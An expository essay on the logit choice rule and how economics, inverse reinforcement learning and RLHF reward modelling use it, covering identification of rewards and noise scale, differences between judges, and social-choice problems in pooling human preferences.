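Researchers in reinforcement learning wanted randomness because a program that learns by trial and error has to keep trying actions that look inferior to find out whether they are better. In 2017 Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded the program for randomness by adding H/β to its reward in every state, where H is again the entropy of its choice. As in a single choice, the program follows the logit rule and the best total it can attain is the log-sum, so both of Rust's equations hold for it. Kang (2026),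 in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give identical action values and choice probabilities when the noise and the entropy bonus are on the same scale, so no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them.

The two models still differ on what the agent is doing, as Rawat and Rust stress. Rust's superintendent never randomises, while the entropy agent does so because its objective rewards randomness. An experiment could separate the two by leaving next month's decision to a loaded die that keeps the engine with the usual probability, 73 percent. The die's result does not depend on what the mechanic found, so in Rust's model using it would lower the superintendent's utility by 0.58 on average, whereas the entropy agent would lose nothing.

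### Action values and whole paths

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They assumed that the expert acts optimally, so a single contrary choice caused the usual problem for a deterministic theory. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for mistakes. They multiplied the prior probability of each possible reward function by the probability of the observed actions under that reward, which they calculated by applying the logit rule to action values. They argued that better actions should be more likely, especially if the observer has confidence in the expert, and that an exponential formula has this property and "is easy to reason with". They called it a Boltzmann-type distribution. They mentioned that economics has a similar problem of eliciting preferences, but did not present it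 as the origin of the formula.

Their model uses a perfect planner's action values, so the person in it chooses noisily now but expects to choose perfectly afterwards. A third possibility is a person who makes mistakes and expects to make more. The bus example gives a different result for each of the three.

| What next month's noise is | Value of next month's choice | Probability of keeping the engine now |
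|---|---|---|
| Circumstances only the superintendent sees, or a taste for mixing | −1.69 | 58% |
| Mistakes the superintendent does not foresee | −2.00 | 50% |
| Mistakes the superintendent foresees | −2.27 | 43% |

All these accounts of the noise imply the same frequencies for single choices. They can imply different frequencies for sequences, because what people expect of the noise in their own later choices affects what they do now. An analyst can use this difference to distinguish the accounts only if the costs are already known. Otherwise, each account can explain the same frequency with a different set of costs.

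Psychologists adopted the same rule to study how people infer each other's intentions. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed participants animated figures moving through simple scenes and asked what the figures were trying to reach. A model that inferred the goals by assuming Boltzmann-rational planning predicted the participants' answers well. Because the participants were interpreting movements that the experimenters had designed, the study supports the rule as a model of how people explain behaviour and is weaker evidence about how they behave. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) nevertheless cites it as evidence that the rule predicts human actions.

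Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the reward of a whole path into the exponent. They applied Jaynes's maximum entropy principle to routes, supposing that the observer knows only their average features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The solution is

P(path) = exp(β × total reward of the path) / [sum of the same expression over all paths]

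Ziebart and colleagues compare the path rule with Ramachandran and Amir's rule using three equally good roads from A to B. Roads 1 and 2 share their first stretch, and road 3 is separate. The driver has two equally good actions at A, so Ramachandran and Amir's rule, which uses a perfect planner's action values, gives road 3 a probability of 50 percent and the others 25 percent each. The path rule gives each road a third. Rust's model does too, because the shared stretch leads to a second choice between two equally good roads, which adds ln 2/β to the stretch's value and so doubles its odds. When actions have deterministic outcomes and γ is 1, multiplying Rust's probabilities along a path gives exactly the path rule's probability.

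Ziebart and colleagues tested both rules on about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 held-out trips, the path rule's most likely route overlapped the driver's route for 78.8 percent of the distance, compared with 77.3 percent for the action-value rule and 72.4 percent for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

The gap between the two rules is even smaller in the largest published application. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) inferred rewards for a road network with 200 million states. Its algorithm assumes that drivers choose noisily for a set number of steps and then follow the best route. With one noisy step it reduces to Ramachandran and Amir's model, and with unlimited noisy steps it reduces to the path rule. In tests on a set of metropolitan areas, the predicted driving route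 matched the actual one exactly in 49.9 percent of trips with one noisy step, 50.1 percent with unlimited steps and 50.3 percent with the best setting in between. A more flexible reward function made a bigger difference, raising the one-step result to 49.9 percent from the 45.2 percent achieved with a simple weighted sum of road features.

Globally, the exact match rate for driving was 49.6 percent with the learned rewards, compared with 42.8 percent with a hand-designed rule based on travel time. Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* reports relative improvements of 16 to 24 percent, and the driving result is at the low end of that range. The data came from people using the app's navigation, so some of them may have been following its directions instead of their own preferences.

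### Luck and intent

The path rule goes wrong when outcomes are partly random. For these cases, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the exponential of each path's reward by the probability of the chance events along it. They describe this as an approximation for when chance has a limited effect on behaviour.

Suppose a driver chooses between a back road, with a reward of 0, and a motorway that is clear half the time and jammed half the time. A clear run has a reward of 3w and a jam has a reward of −3w, where w is how much the driver cares about time. The motorway's average reward is 0 whatever w is, so under Rust's model the driver takes it half the time. Under the path rule with w = 1 and β = 1, the back road has a weight of 1, the clear run 0.5 × e³ = 10.0 and the jam 0.5 × e⁻³ = 0.02. The rule therefore predicts that 91 percent of all trips will be clear runs on the motorway, because it treats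 the traffic as part of the driver's choice.

An observer who uses this rule to infer w will mistake luck for a preference. If the driver takes the motorway and has a clear run, the rule gives that trip a probability of 0.91 when w = 1 and 0.002 when w = −1, so the driver seems to want to save time. If the driver hits a jam, the two probabilities swap and the driver seems to enjoy delays, even though the decision was the same. Over many trips, good and bad luck balance out and the estimate settles at w = 0, which describes a driver who does not care about time. Under Rust's model, these choices contain no information about w, and an observer would have to watch the driver in a situation where the averages differ.

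Ziebart and two colleagues corrected the error in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in people's actions, given what they know when they act, and leaves out the randomness of the world. This again gives the smoothed Bellman equation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) show that this method and Rust's, which originated independently, are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features. A 2017 paper had linked the causal method to another technique from economics, but Sanghvi and colleagues write that they were the first to connect it explicitly with Rust's algorithm and two of its successors.

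The connection may have taken so long partly because the fields had different aims. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics as an "inference culture", which tries to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", which tries to act in it. Whether the noise is error or hidden information hardly matters for predicting a taxi's route.

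### Comparisons of behaviour

The reward models behind today's language models come from a different line of work. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. They assumed that the probability of preferring a clip follows the logit rule, with a clip's value equal to the sum of its rewards. They credited the rule to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry and the psychologists Luce and Roger Shepard, so it came from statistics and psychology rather than from Rust's theory of planning.

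Christiano and colleagues also added a tremble, a 10 percent chance that the judge answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions similar models in inverse reinforcement learning, in which the expert acts rationally apart from sparse deviations.

Adding up the rewards in a clip does not account for where the clip ends. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each move, and two clips begin with it five moves from its goal. In one clip the robot makes three moves towards the goal, and in the other it makes three moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the model of Christiano and colleagues predicts that judges will be evenly divided, though nearly anyone would prefer the first.

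In 2022 Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed putting regret into the exponent instead. A clip's regret is the sum of how far each action's value falls short of the value of the best action available. The robot that moves towards the goal has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 6 because it wastes three moves and needs three more to undo them. With β = 1, the predicted probability of preferring the first clip is 99.8 percent. Regret also does not depend on luck, so a driver who sensibly takes the motorway has the same regret whether or not there is a jam.

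Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. Rewards inferred under the regret model also led to better behaviour. But the regret model assumes that judges have a good idea of what the best action would have been, which is more plausible in a small game than in a task the judges could not do themselves.

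The distinction disappears when a language model gives one complete answer to a prompt, because that answer is a single action. Its total reward equals its action value, and its regret is a constant minus that value. The constant cancels when a judge compares two answers to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a second logit rule to do without a separate reward model. In RLHF, developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. If κ is the size of the penalty and P₀ is the starting model's probability for an answer, the best probability is proportional to P₀ × exp(r/κ), the same weighted formula that Matějka and McKay derived from costly attention. Solving for the reward gives

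r(answer) = κ ln[P(answer)/P₀(answer)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when a judge compares two answers to the same prompt, so developers can substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model's own probabilities to fit the judgements.

The first logit rule describes the judges' noise, and the second describes how the language model responds to reward. If 73 percent of judges prefer answer 1, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that its reward is about 1 higher than that of answer 2. With κ = 0.1, a common setting, the language model should multiply the odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes it nearly certain to choose answer 1 over answer 2.

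### A recipe for other kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan noticed that researchers were using the logit rule for many kinds of human behaviour, and turned it into a general method. An analyst specifies the options the person could have chosen, maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, and assumes that the person chose by the logit rule, with each option valued at the reward of its behaviour. If an option could lead to several behaviours, its value is their average reward. Jeon and colleagues cite Luce, Bradley and Terry as earlier users of the rule in economics, although none of them was an economist.

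| Evidence | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Switching a robot off | Pressing the switch, or doing nothing | The robot stays where it is, or carries on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | A random choice among behaviours that comply |
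| Reward or punishment | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

The off switch shows how the inference works. Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug, and its programmers don't know whether the owner minds. Stopping is worth 0 to the owner either way, while carrying on is worth 1 if the owner doesn't mind and −1 if the owner does. With β = 2, an owner who minds presses the switch with probability 0.88, and one who doesn't mind presses it with probability 0.12. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a press raises the probability that the owner minds to 88 percent. With β = 0.5, it rises only to 62 percent, because a less precise owner is more likely to have pressed the switch by mistake.

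What an analyst infers from an instruction depends on which other instructions the analyst thinks the person could have given. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. An analyst who includes "Stand still" among the options can therefore infer that the person wanted something else. However, the analyst has to guess the options and may get them wrong.

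The recipe also lets an analyst combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative early on, when little was known about the reward, and that comparisons were better for refining the estimate later.

Whether luck causes an error depends on how the analyst describes the options. The recipe repeats the path rule's error if the analyst treats a demonstration as a choice of a completed trip, as in the table. The error disappears if the analyst treats it as a choice of road and maps each road to all the trips that might result, because the average reward then goes into the exponent.

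### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Even if people follow the logit rule exactly, and the analyst knows β, γ and the effects of every action, their behaviour does not reveal a unique reward function. Their choice probabilities determine only the differences between action values in each state. With two actions, that is one number per state, but each state has two unknown rewards, one for each action.

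Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described the resulting ambiguity in 1999 under the name of potential-based shaping. Pick any number h(s) for each state and define a new reward:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × [average of h(s′) over the possible next states s′] − h(s)

The person now receives a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving. Every action value in state s falls by the same amount, h(s), so the choice probabilities do not change. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which an analyst sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. This reward explains the behaviour perfectly by assuming that the person likes doing whatever they usually do.

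The ambiguity affects predictions only when the environment changes. Suppose a driver can reach work by a bridge or a tunnel in 20 minutes, and uses each half the time. The true reward is minus the travel time in minutes, with γ = 1 and β = 1. A shaped reward that adds 5 for heading to the bridge and subtracts 5 for leaving it predicts the same behaviour. The police then start sending everyone who heads for the bridge to the tunnel instead, which makes that trip 23 minutes long. Under the true reward, a driver who knows about the diversion heads for the bridge 5 percent of the time. Under the shaped reward, the predicted share is 88 percent, because the driver gets the bonus of 5 but never reaches the bridge, so the 5 is never subtracted.

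Barnes and colleagues avoid this failure because they attach rewards to moves from one road segment to the next. A shaping term would then depend on where the driver actually went, so it would still cancel after a diversion. The term is not guaranteed to cancel when actions have uncertain effects and the reward attaches to the action. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward function comes from city driving. If that reward mixes preferences with the way city traffic behaves, the car may drive badly in the countryside.

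Economists usually resolve the ambiguity with an anchor action, an action whose reward they assume they know in every state. Taking logarithms of the logit rule gives V(s) = Q(s,a) − (1/β) ln P(a in s) for any action. Applying this to the anchor produces one equation per state,

Q(s,anchor) = r(s,anchor) + γ × [average of Q(s′,anchor) − (1/β) ln P(anchor in s′)]

in which only the anchor's action values are unknown. Once the analyst has solved for them, the observed odds give the other action values, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the rewards.

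Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people reading serialised fiction. The study uses stopping as the anchor and gives it a reward of zero. This assumption is reasonable, but the estimated rewards depend on it. If readers who stop at a cliffhanger feel frustrated, stopping there is worth less than zero, and the estimated rewards for reading on will be wrong. The model would still fit every choice, so no data from the same environment could reveal the mistake.

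Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that observing a person in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different effects identifies the reward up to a constant. For example, an observer who watched the driver both before and during the diversion would see that the bridge had no special appeal.

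## The noise scale, strength of preference and differences between people

An analyst who does not know β faces a further ambiguity, which choices alone cannot resolve. Taking logarithms of the odds in the two-option logit rule gives

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = β × [V(A) − V(B)]

Choice frequencies determine the product of β and the difference in value, but neither factor separately. If someone picks A over B 88 percent of the time, the product is about 2. A may be worth 2 more than B to a person with β = 1, or 4 more to a person with β = 0.5. Doubling every value and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so recording more choices does not separate the two.

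Analysts get round this by fixing either the noise or the scale of the values. Developers of reward models set β to 1, which makes the noise the unit of reward, so two answers differ by 1 if judges pick the better one 73 percent of the time. This convention does little harm for a single person, because ratios of value differences don't depend on it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, fit a logit rule to the diagnoses that language models make, with one cost for a false alarm and another for a missed illness. They fix the size of the noise and report only the ratios of the costs. Costs of 2 and 8 fit a model's choices exactly as well as costs of 4 and 16 with twice the noise, and in both cases missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm.

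### Careful people and people who care

The convention matters when an analyst compares people. Suppose Ada picks the more accurate of two answers 95 percent of the time and Ben picks it 73 percent of the time. If β = 1 for both, accuracy is worth 3 to Ada and 1 to Ben. But accuracy could also be worth 1 to both, with Ada reading carefully (β = 3) and Ben hurrying (β = 1). Or Ben might never make a mistake but also care about tone, which the analyst has not recorded. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define differences in scale in this last way, as differences in how much the factors outside a model affect people's choices relative to the factors inside it.

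The choices are the same under both explanations, but a developer who wanted to give more weight to people who care more would favour Ada under the first and treat the two people equally under the second.

Economists can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring value in money. Suppose Ada and Ben also choose between subscriptions with different prices. Ada's choices imply a weight of 3 on accuracy and 1.5 on each dollar, and Ben's imply 1 and 0.25. Dividing the accuracy weight by the dollar weight cancels β. Ada would pay $2 for the extra accuracy, and Ben would pay $4, even though his choices looked less decided. Comparing the strength of their preferences this way still assumes that a dollar matters equally to both, which is doubtful if one of them is much poorer. Also, the comparisons that developers collect to train language models usually don't include prices.

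Different kinds of feedback raise the same difficulty. Jeon, Milli and Dragan give each kind its own β. If a driver's demonstrations and comparisons of video clips reflect the same reward function, the analyst can estimate from the data that the comparisons are, for example, twice as precise, although the common unit remains arbitrary. If the driver is more cautious at the wheel than when judging clips, the two kinds of feedback reflect different reward functions, and the analyst may mistake part of the difference in values for a difference in precision.

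### Separating scale from taste

In 1993, the marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for comparing two groups. Suppose one group of judges gives accuracy a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.5, while a second group gives them weights of 2 and 1. The ratio is the same, so a single set of preferences with two levels of noise fits both groups. If the second group's weights were 2 and 0.5 instead, no change of scale could make them match the first group's. Swait and Louviere's test first fits shared weights with a free relative scale and checks whether separate weights for each group would fit much better. The analyst tests whether the scales are equal only if separate weights don't fit much better.

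The test can reject the claim that two groups have the same relative preferences, but it cannot show that the second group is less noisy, because people who cared twice as much about everything would produce the same weights. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe models in which the noise depends on characteristics of the person or the task, but these models also assume that the groups have the same preferences.

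Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, extended the idea from groups to individuals. They started from the mixed logit model, in which everyone follows the logit rule but with their own weights, treated as random draws from a population distribution. Some researchers had argued that much of the variation in these weights is really variation in scale, with all of a person's weights rising or falling together. Fiebig and colleagues compared the usual mixed logit with a model in which people differ only in scale and with a general model that allows both kinds of difference. On all ten of their data sets, a model with differences in scale beat the usual mixed logit on two criteria that penalise extra parameters. Such models could accommodate both consumers who decide almost entirely on one attribute and those who choose nearly at random.

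Hess and Train object to the interpretation. Mixed logit has always allowed a person's weights to be correlated, and differences in scale are one of many sources of correlation. In their example, people who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, which raises the correlation between the two weights. People who dislike borrowing prefer rebates, which lowers it. Differences in scale would also raise it. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would be the combined result of all three, and no analysis of the choices can separate their effects.

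With ten weights, a full mixed logit has 45 correlations to estimate. The general model in its usual form replaces them with a single scale parameter, so that parameter picks up whatever correlation the data contain. An analyst can force a separation between scale and tastes by assuming, for example, that scale has a lognormal distribution and tastes have a normal one. But then the estimate of scale is just the part of the variation that looks more lognormal than normal.

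Hess and Train are right about identification, since scale and taste enter the choice probabilities only as a product. Fiebig and colleagues' results on fit can still be valid, because one common factor may describe compactly how weights vary. Hess and Train cite a later comparison by Michael Keane and Nada Wasi, also on ten data sets, in which full correlation, scale alone and no correlation each did best on some of them. Someone predicting sales can pick whichever model fits and ignore what the parameter is called, but the fit doesn't show whose preferences are stronger.

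### Judges with their own precision

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, bring Fiebig and colleagues' approach into reward learning for language models. They let precision depend on characteristics x of the judge, such as age or education:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x)[r(1) − r(2)]))

Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward with precision held fixed and adjusting precision with the reward held fixed. To fix the scale of the rewards, they require β(x) to include a term that the analyst specifies in advance. For example, β(x) might be 1 plus an unknown coefficient times the judge's years of experience, so a judge with no experience has a precision of 1. Without that 1, doubling the coefficient and halving every reward would leave the predicted choices unchanged. Liu, Lu and Sun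 also show that having to estimate precision makes the reward estimates less certain, and they derive confidence intervals that account for this. In simulations, their 95 percent intervals contained the true values about 95 percent of the time.

The model assumes that all judges share one reward function, so Hess and Train's objection applies to it. Liu, Lu and Sun allow β(x) to be negative, and interpret a negative value as indicating a non-expert or even adversarial judge. But a group that sincerely wants the opposite of what most judges want would also get a negative β. Suppose most judges like long answers and the oldest judges like short ones. The model could fit the oldest judges with a negative β, and each of their votes for a short answer would then raise the estimated reward of the long one.

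*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) makes β random instead of tying it to the judge's characteristics. It averages the choice probability in direct preference optimisation over a distribution of β, and learns that distribution along with the language model. The paper reports an overall improvement of 11.2 points on one small model, and larger gains where the inferred variation in preference strength was greater.

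Imai and colleagues describe the learned distribution as a measure of how much people differ in the strength of their preferences, but the data can be explained without such differences. If β is drawn independently for each comparison, the averaged probability is still an increasing function of the reward difference alone, so the model is another form of Fechner error with a different distribution of noise. One person whose noise had that distribution would produce the same data as a population with varying strengths of preference. The choice of unit also affects one of their measures, the gap in log probability between the preferred and rejected answers. Averaging over β flattens the curve, so fitting the same choices requires a larger gap, and some of the reported increase may be a change of unit.

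### Cardinal values from noise and from lotteries

A cardinal scale shows how far apart options are as well as their order. The logit rule derives such a scale from the noise in people's choices, and expected utility theory derives one from their choices between lotteries. Suppose a judge compares three replies to a factual question: a wrong answer, "I don't know" and a right answer. The judge prefers "I don't know" to the wrong answer 73 percent of the time and the right answer to "I don't know" 88 percent of the time. The logit rule then puts the three replies at 0, 1 and 3, so "I don't know" is a third of the way from the wrong answer to the right one.

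For the other scale, an analyst asks the judge what chance of being right an attempted answer would need before the judge preferred it to "I don't know". If the judge says 80 percent, "I don't know" has a utility of 0.8 on a scale where the wrong answer is 0 and the right one is 1.

The two scales agree if people choose by the logit rule, V is expected utility and β is the same for every choice. Neither theory alone implies this. The axioms of expected utility constrain preferences between lotteries but not noise, and Luce's axiom yields values for sure outcomes without using lotteries. One reason to expect the scales to disagree is that noise depends partly on how easy two options are to tell apart. A judge might reject a reply with a spelling mistake 99 percent of the time and a reply with a wrong drug dose only 60 percent of the time, because the dose is harder to check. Under the logit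 rule with a constant β, these rates would imply that the spelling mistake is about 11 times as bad as the wrong dose.

Lotteries are less vulnerable to this problem because the analyst can look for the point where the person switches from one option to the other. The two values are equal there, so the logit rule gives each option a probability of one half whatever β is. Suppose a doctor treats patients only when their chance of illness is above 20 percent. At 20 percent, the two possible mistakes do equal harm on average, so a missed illness must be 0.8/0.2, or four times, as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The analyst would infer the same ratio from a doctor who departs from this rule equally often on either side of the threshold.

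The uncertainty makes this inference possible. If every patient were almost certainly ill or almost certainly healthy, doctors with very different priorities would make the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analysed decisions like these, in which a person chooses between two actions without knowing the true state of the world. They proved that preferences are easier to identify when the decision is more uncertain, and that an observer can sometimes recover them exactly even when the person decides suboptimally.

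To infer how a doctor weighs the two possible mistakes, treating a healthy patient and failing to treat a sick one, an observer needs to know what the doctor believes about the risk. A doctor who treats at a true risk of 20 percent may think the risk is 50 percent and regard the two mistakes as equally bad. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5 and other language models for the probability of illness separately from the decision in four diagnostic tasks. The decisions were fairly consistent with the stated probabilities and a fixed set of weights on the mistakes, but all the models did poorly at describing the weights that explained their own decisions and at adopting weights that a user specified.

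Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, study choices between lotteries with logit noise. They require only that utility rises with money at a bounded and non-increasing rate and runs from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best, without assuming a formula such as CRRA. Fixing the range gives β a definite value, because the noise can then be measured against the utility gap between the worst and best outcomes. Chen and Liu prove that, with suitably chosen lotteries, the estimated utilities approach the true ones as the number of choices grows.

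Their proof assumes that a single noise scale applies to all lotteries, and their numerical tests use a simulated person, so the work doesn't show whether the two scales match in real people. If they differ, maximum likelihood will produce a compromise, because it uses the frequencies of all choices as well as the tipping points. Fixing the range doesn't make people comparable either, because it gives everyone the same distance between worst and best, whether the worst outcome would ruin them or merely annoy them.

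### Maximising a reward read from noise

A system that knows the reward of every available answer needs only the ranking to pick the best one, but the sizes of the rewards also matter when the system is uncertain and maximises average reward. Suppose a developer trains a language model with the rewards above (0 for a wrong answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 3 for a right answer). If the model has a probability p of being right, attempting an answer earns 3p on average, so it will attempt one whenever p is above a third, although the judge wanted it to do so only above 80 percent.

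| Chance that the attempt is right | Average reward of attempting, with "I don't know" at 1 | Expected utility of attempting, with "I don't know" at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9, so abstain | 0.3, so abstain |
| 50% | 1.5, so attempt | 0.5, so abstain |
| 90% | 2.7, so attempt | 0.9, so attempt |

More comparisons of finished replies would not correct the error, because the reward model already predicts those comparisons perfectly. The developer would have to ask the judge about the risk itself, for example whether they would prefer a system that always attempts an answer and is right 60 percent of the time or one that says "I don't know".

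### Many people fitted as one

When developers pool judgements, they fit one reward function to people who may want different things. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of reward, and the other 40 percent prefer B to A by 4. On average B is better by 1, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1. Each person judges the pair once, and the developer fits a single reward function with β set to 1. The fitted reward depends on how precise the judges really are.

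| True β of every judge | Majority picking A | Minority picking A | Everyone picking A | Fitted reward of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 40% | 48% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 45% | −0.22 |
| 3 | 95% | 0% | 57% | +0.29 |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 60% | +0.41 |

The pooled reward gets worse as judges become more careful. Noisy judges often vote against their own mild preferences but seldom against their strong ones, so the vote total partly reflects how strongly people feel. If judges make no mistakes, each person's vote counts the same however much they care, and the majority wins.

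*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results that make this general. Pooled comparisons determine the average strength of preference only if the probability of choosing an option rises linearly with the difference in value. The logit curve is nearly linear for small differences, which is why dividing −0.10 by the true β works in the first row of the table, giving almost exactly −1. The curve flattens for larger differences. Paul Gölz and colleagues measured the possible loss as the ratio of the best attainable average reward to the average reward of the answer that pooled learning selects. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to the judges' precision. Any method that uses only one comparison from each judge has a worst-case ratio of at least about half the precision, so a better formula could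 reduce the loss but not remove it.

The calculation that B is better also assumes that everyone has the same β. In the second row, the minority picks A 2 percent of the time, but they would do the same if they preferred B by only 1 and had a β of 4. The average would then favour A by 0.2, so the same judgements can support opposite conclusions about which answer is better for the people who made them.

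### Pooled rewards and the Borda count

Pooling judgements of more than two answers also scores the answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. In reward learning, an answer's Borda score is the share of judgements it wins against a randomly drawn rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning combines judgements in this way across hidden contexts. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the training data, such as the judge's identity or whether the judge was looking for helpfulness or harmlessness.

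Halpern and colleagues prove that ranking answers by fitted reward gives the same order as ranking them by win rate, provided the data are unlimited and every answer can have its own reward. This holds even when the data don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate against its rivals equals its actual win rate, because otherwise changing its reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so the two rankings match. Ernst Zermelo, and later Bradley and Terry, had found the equality of predicted and actual wins decades earlier for data that do follow the model.

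Suppose 60 percent of judges rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons. B wins 40 percent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, or 70 percent overall. C wins 20 percent. If the developer samples each pair equally often, the fitted reward of B is about 0.31 higher than that of A. The model predicts that 58 percent of judges prefer B to A, although only 40 percent do. Without C in the data, A would have the higher reward.

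The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. This may be a reasonable compromise, though Halpern and colleagues note the standard criticism that it favours bland answers. But developers who use the Bradley-Terry model to describe noise have also, probably without meaning to, adopted a voting rule.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards dishonesty. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B would win only 40 percent of its comparisons and C would win 50 percent, leaving A on top with 60 percent. They propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that judges may have disagreed for reasons the data don't record. In their experiments with chatbots, this method detected such hidden context and made the chatbots less vulnerable to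 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training.

### Disagreements that no single reward can represent

Some patterns of pooled judgements do not fit any reward function. Suppose a third of judges rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the pooled preferences form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same frequencies in an example. To fit them, a logit model would need A's reward to be ln 2 higher than B's, B's to be ln 2 higher than C's, and C's to be ln 2 higher than A's. These differences would add up to 2.08, but the differences in reward around a cycle always add up to zero.

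Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts. The first arises when the model cannot distinguish different answers, and the second from conflicts between comparisons, including cycles, that no reward can fit. A more detailed representation of the answers reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more conflicts. In their experiments on synthetic and real preference data, total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

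A model with a more detailed representation can always give answers the same rewards as a coarser model, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring function, its best possible fit cannot be worse. The optimum at an intermediate level of detail must therefore come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

A restricted reward function, once fitted, can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every judge agrees on which is better. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Luise Ge and colleagues that shows this for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so the weights that fit best overall may reverse a unanimous preference.

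### Several answers from each person

Econometricians would respond to such disagreement with a mixed logit. If the population contains several types of people, each with their own values, the probability of one person's whole series of choices is

P(series) = sum over types of [share of the type × product of that type's logit probabilities]

Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. Because the mixed logit is so flexible, a good fit is weak evidence for any particular account of the types of people in the sample.

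To estimate the types, an analyst needs more than one choice from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that a single comparison per judge cannot distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, because each answer is chosen half the time in both. A second comparison distinguishes them because someone who is indifferent gives the same answer twice only half the time, whereas someone with a strong preference nearly always does. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per judge are enough to recover the whole distribution of types. In the earlier example with β = 1, an analyst could learn from repeated judgements that one group picks A 73 percent of the time and another picks it 2 percent of the time, but not whether the second group cares more or judges more carefully.

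That gap matters when a developer combines the estimates. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose methods that work from each person's own preferences instead of pooling the judgements. Their main method adds up individual utilities. They justify this with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society all satisfy the axioms of expected utility and society is indifferent whenever every individual is.

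Harsanyi's theorem applies to utilities that represent preferences between lotteries. Wojtowicz and colleagues model each person's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the noise in those choices sets the unit of utility. The theorem supports adding these utilities across people only if the two scales agree for each person, and even then it does not determine how much weight each person gets. With equal weights, a person with β = 4 has four times the influence of an equally concerned person with β = 1.

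Counting strength of preference also gives people a reason to exaggerate it, which they can do here just by answering with perfect consistency. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe an alternative that removes this incentive by recording only which option each person prefers on each question and counting those preferences as votes. In the example with two answers, A would then win by 60 to 40, no matter how much the minority stood to lose.

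## Why logit noise can make a more risk-averse person take more risks

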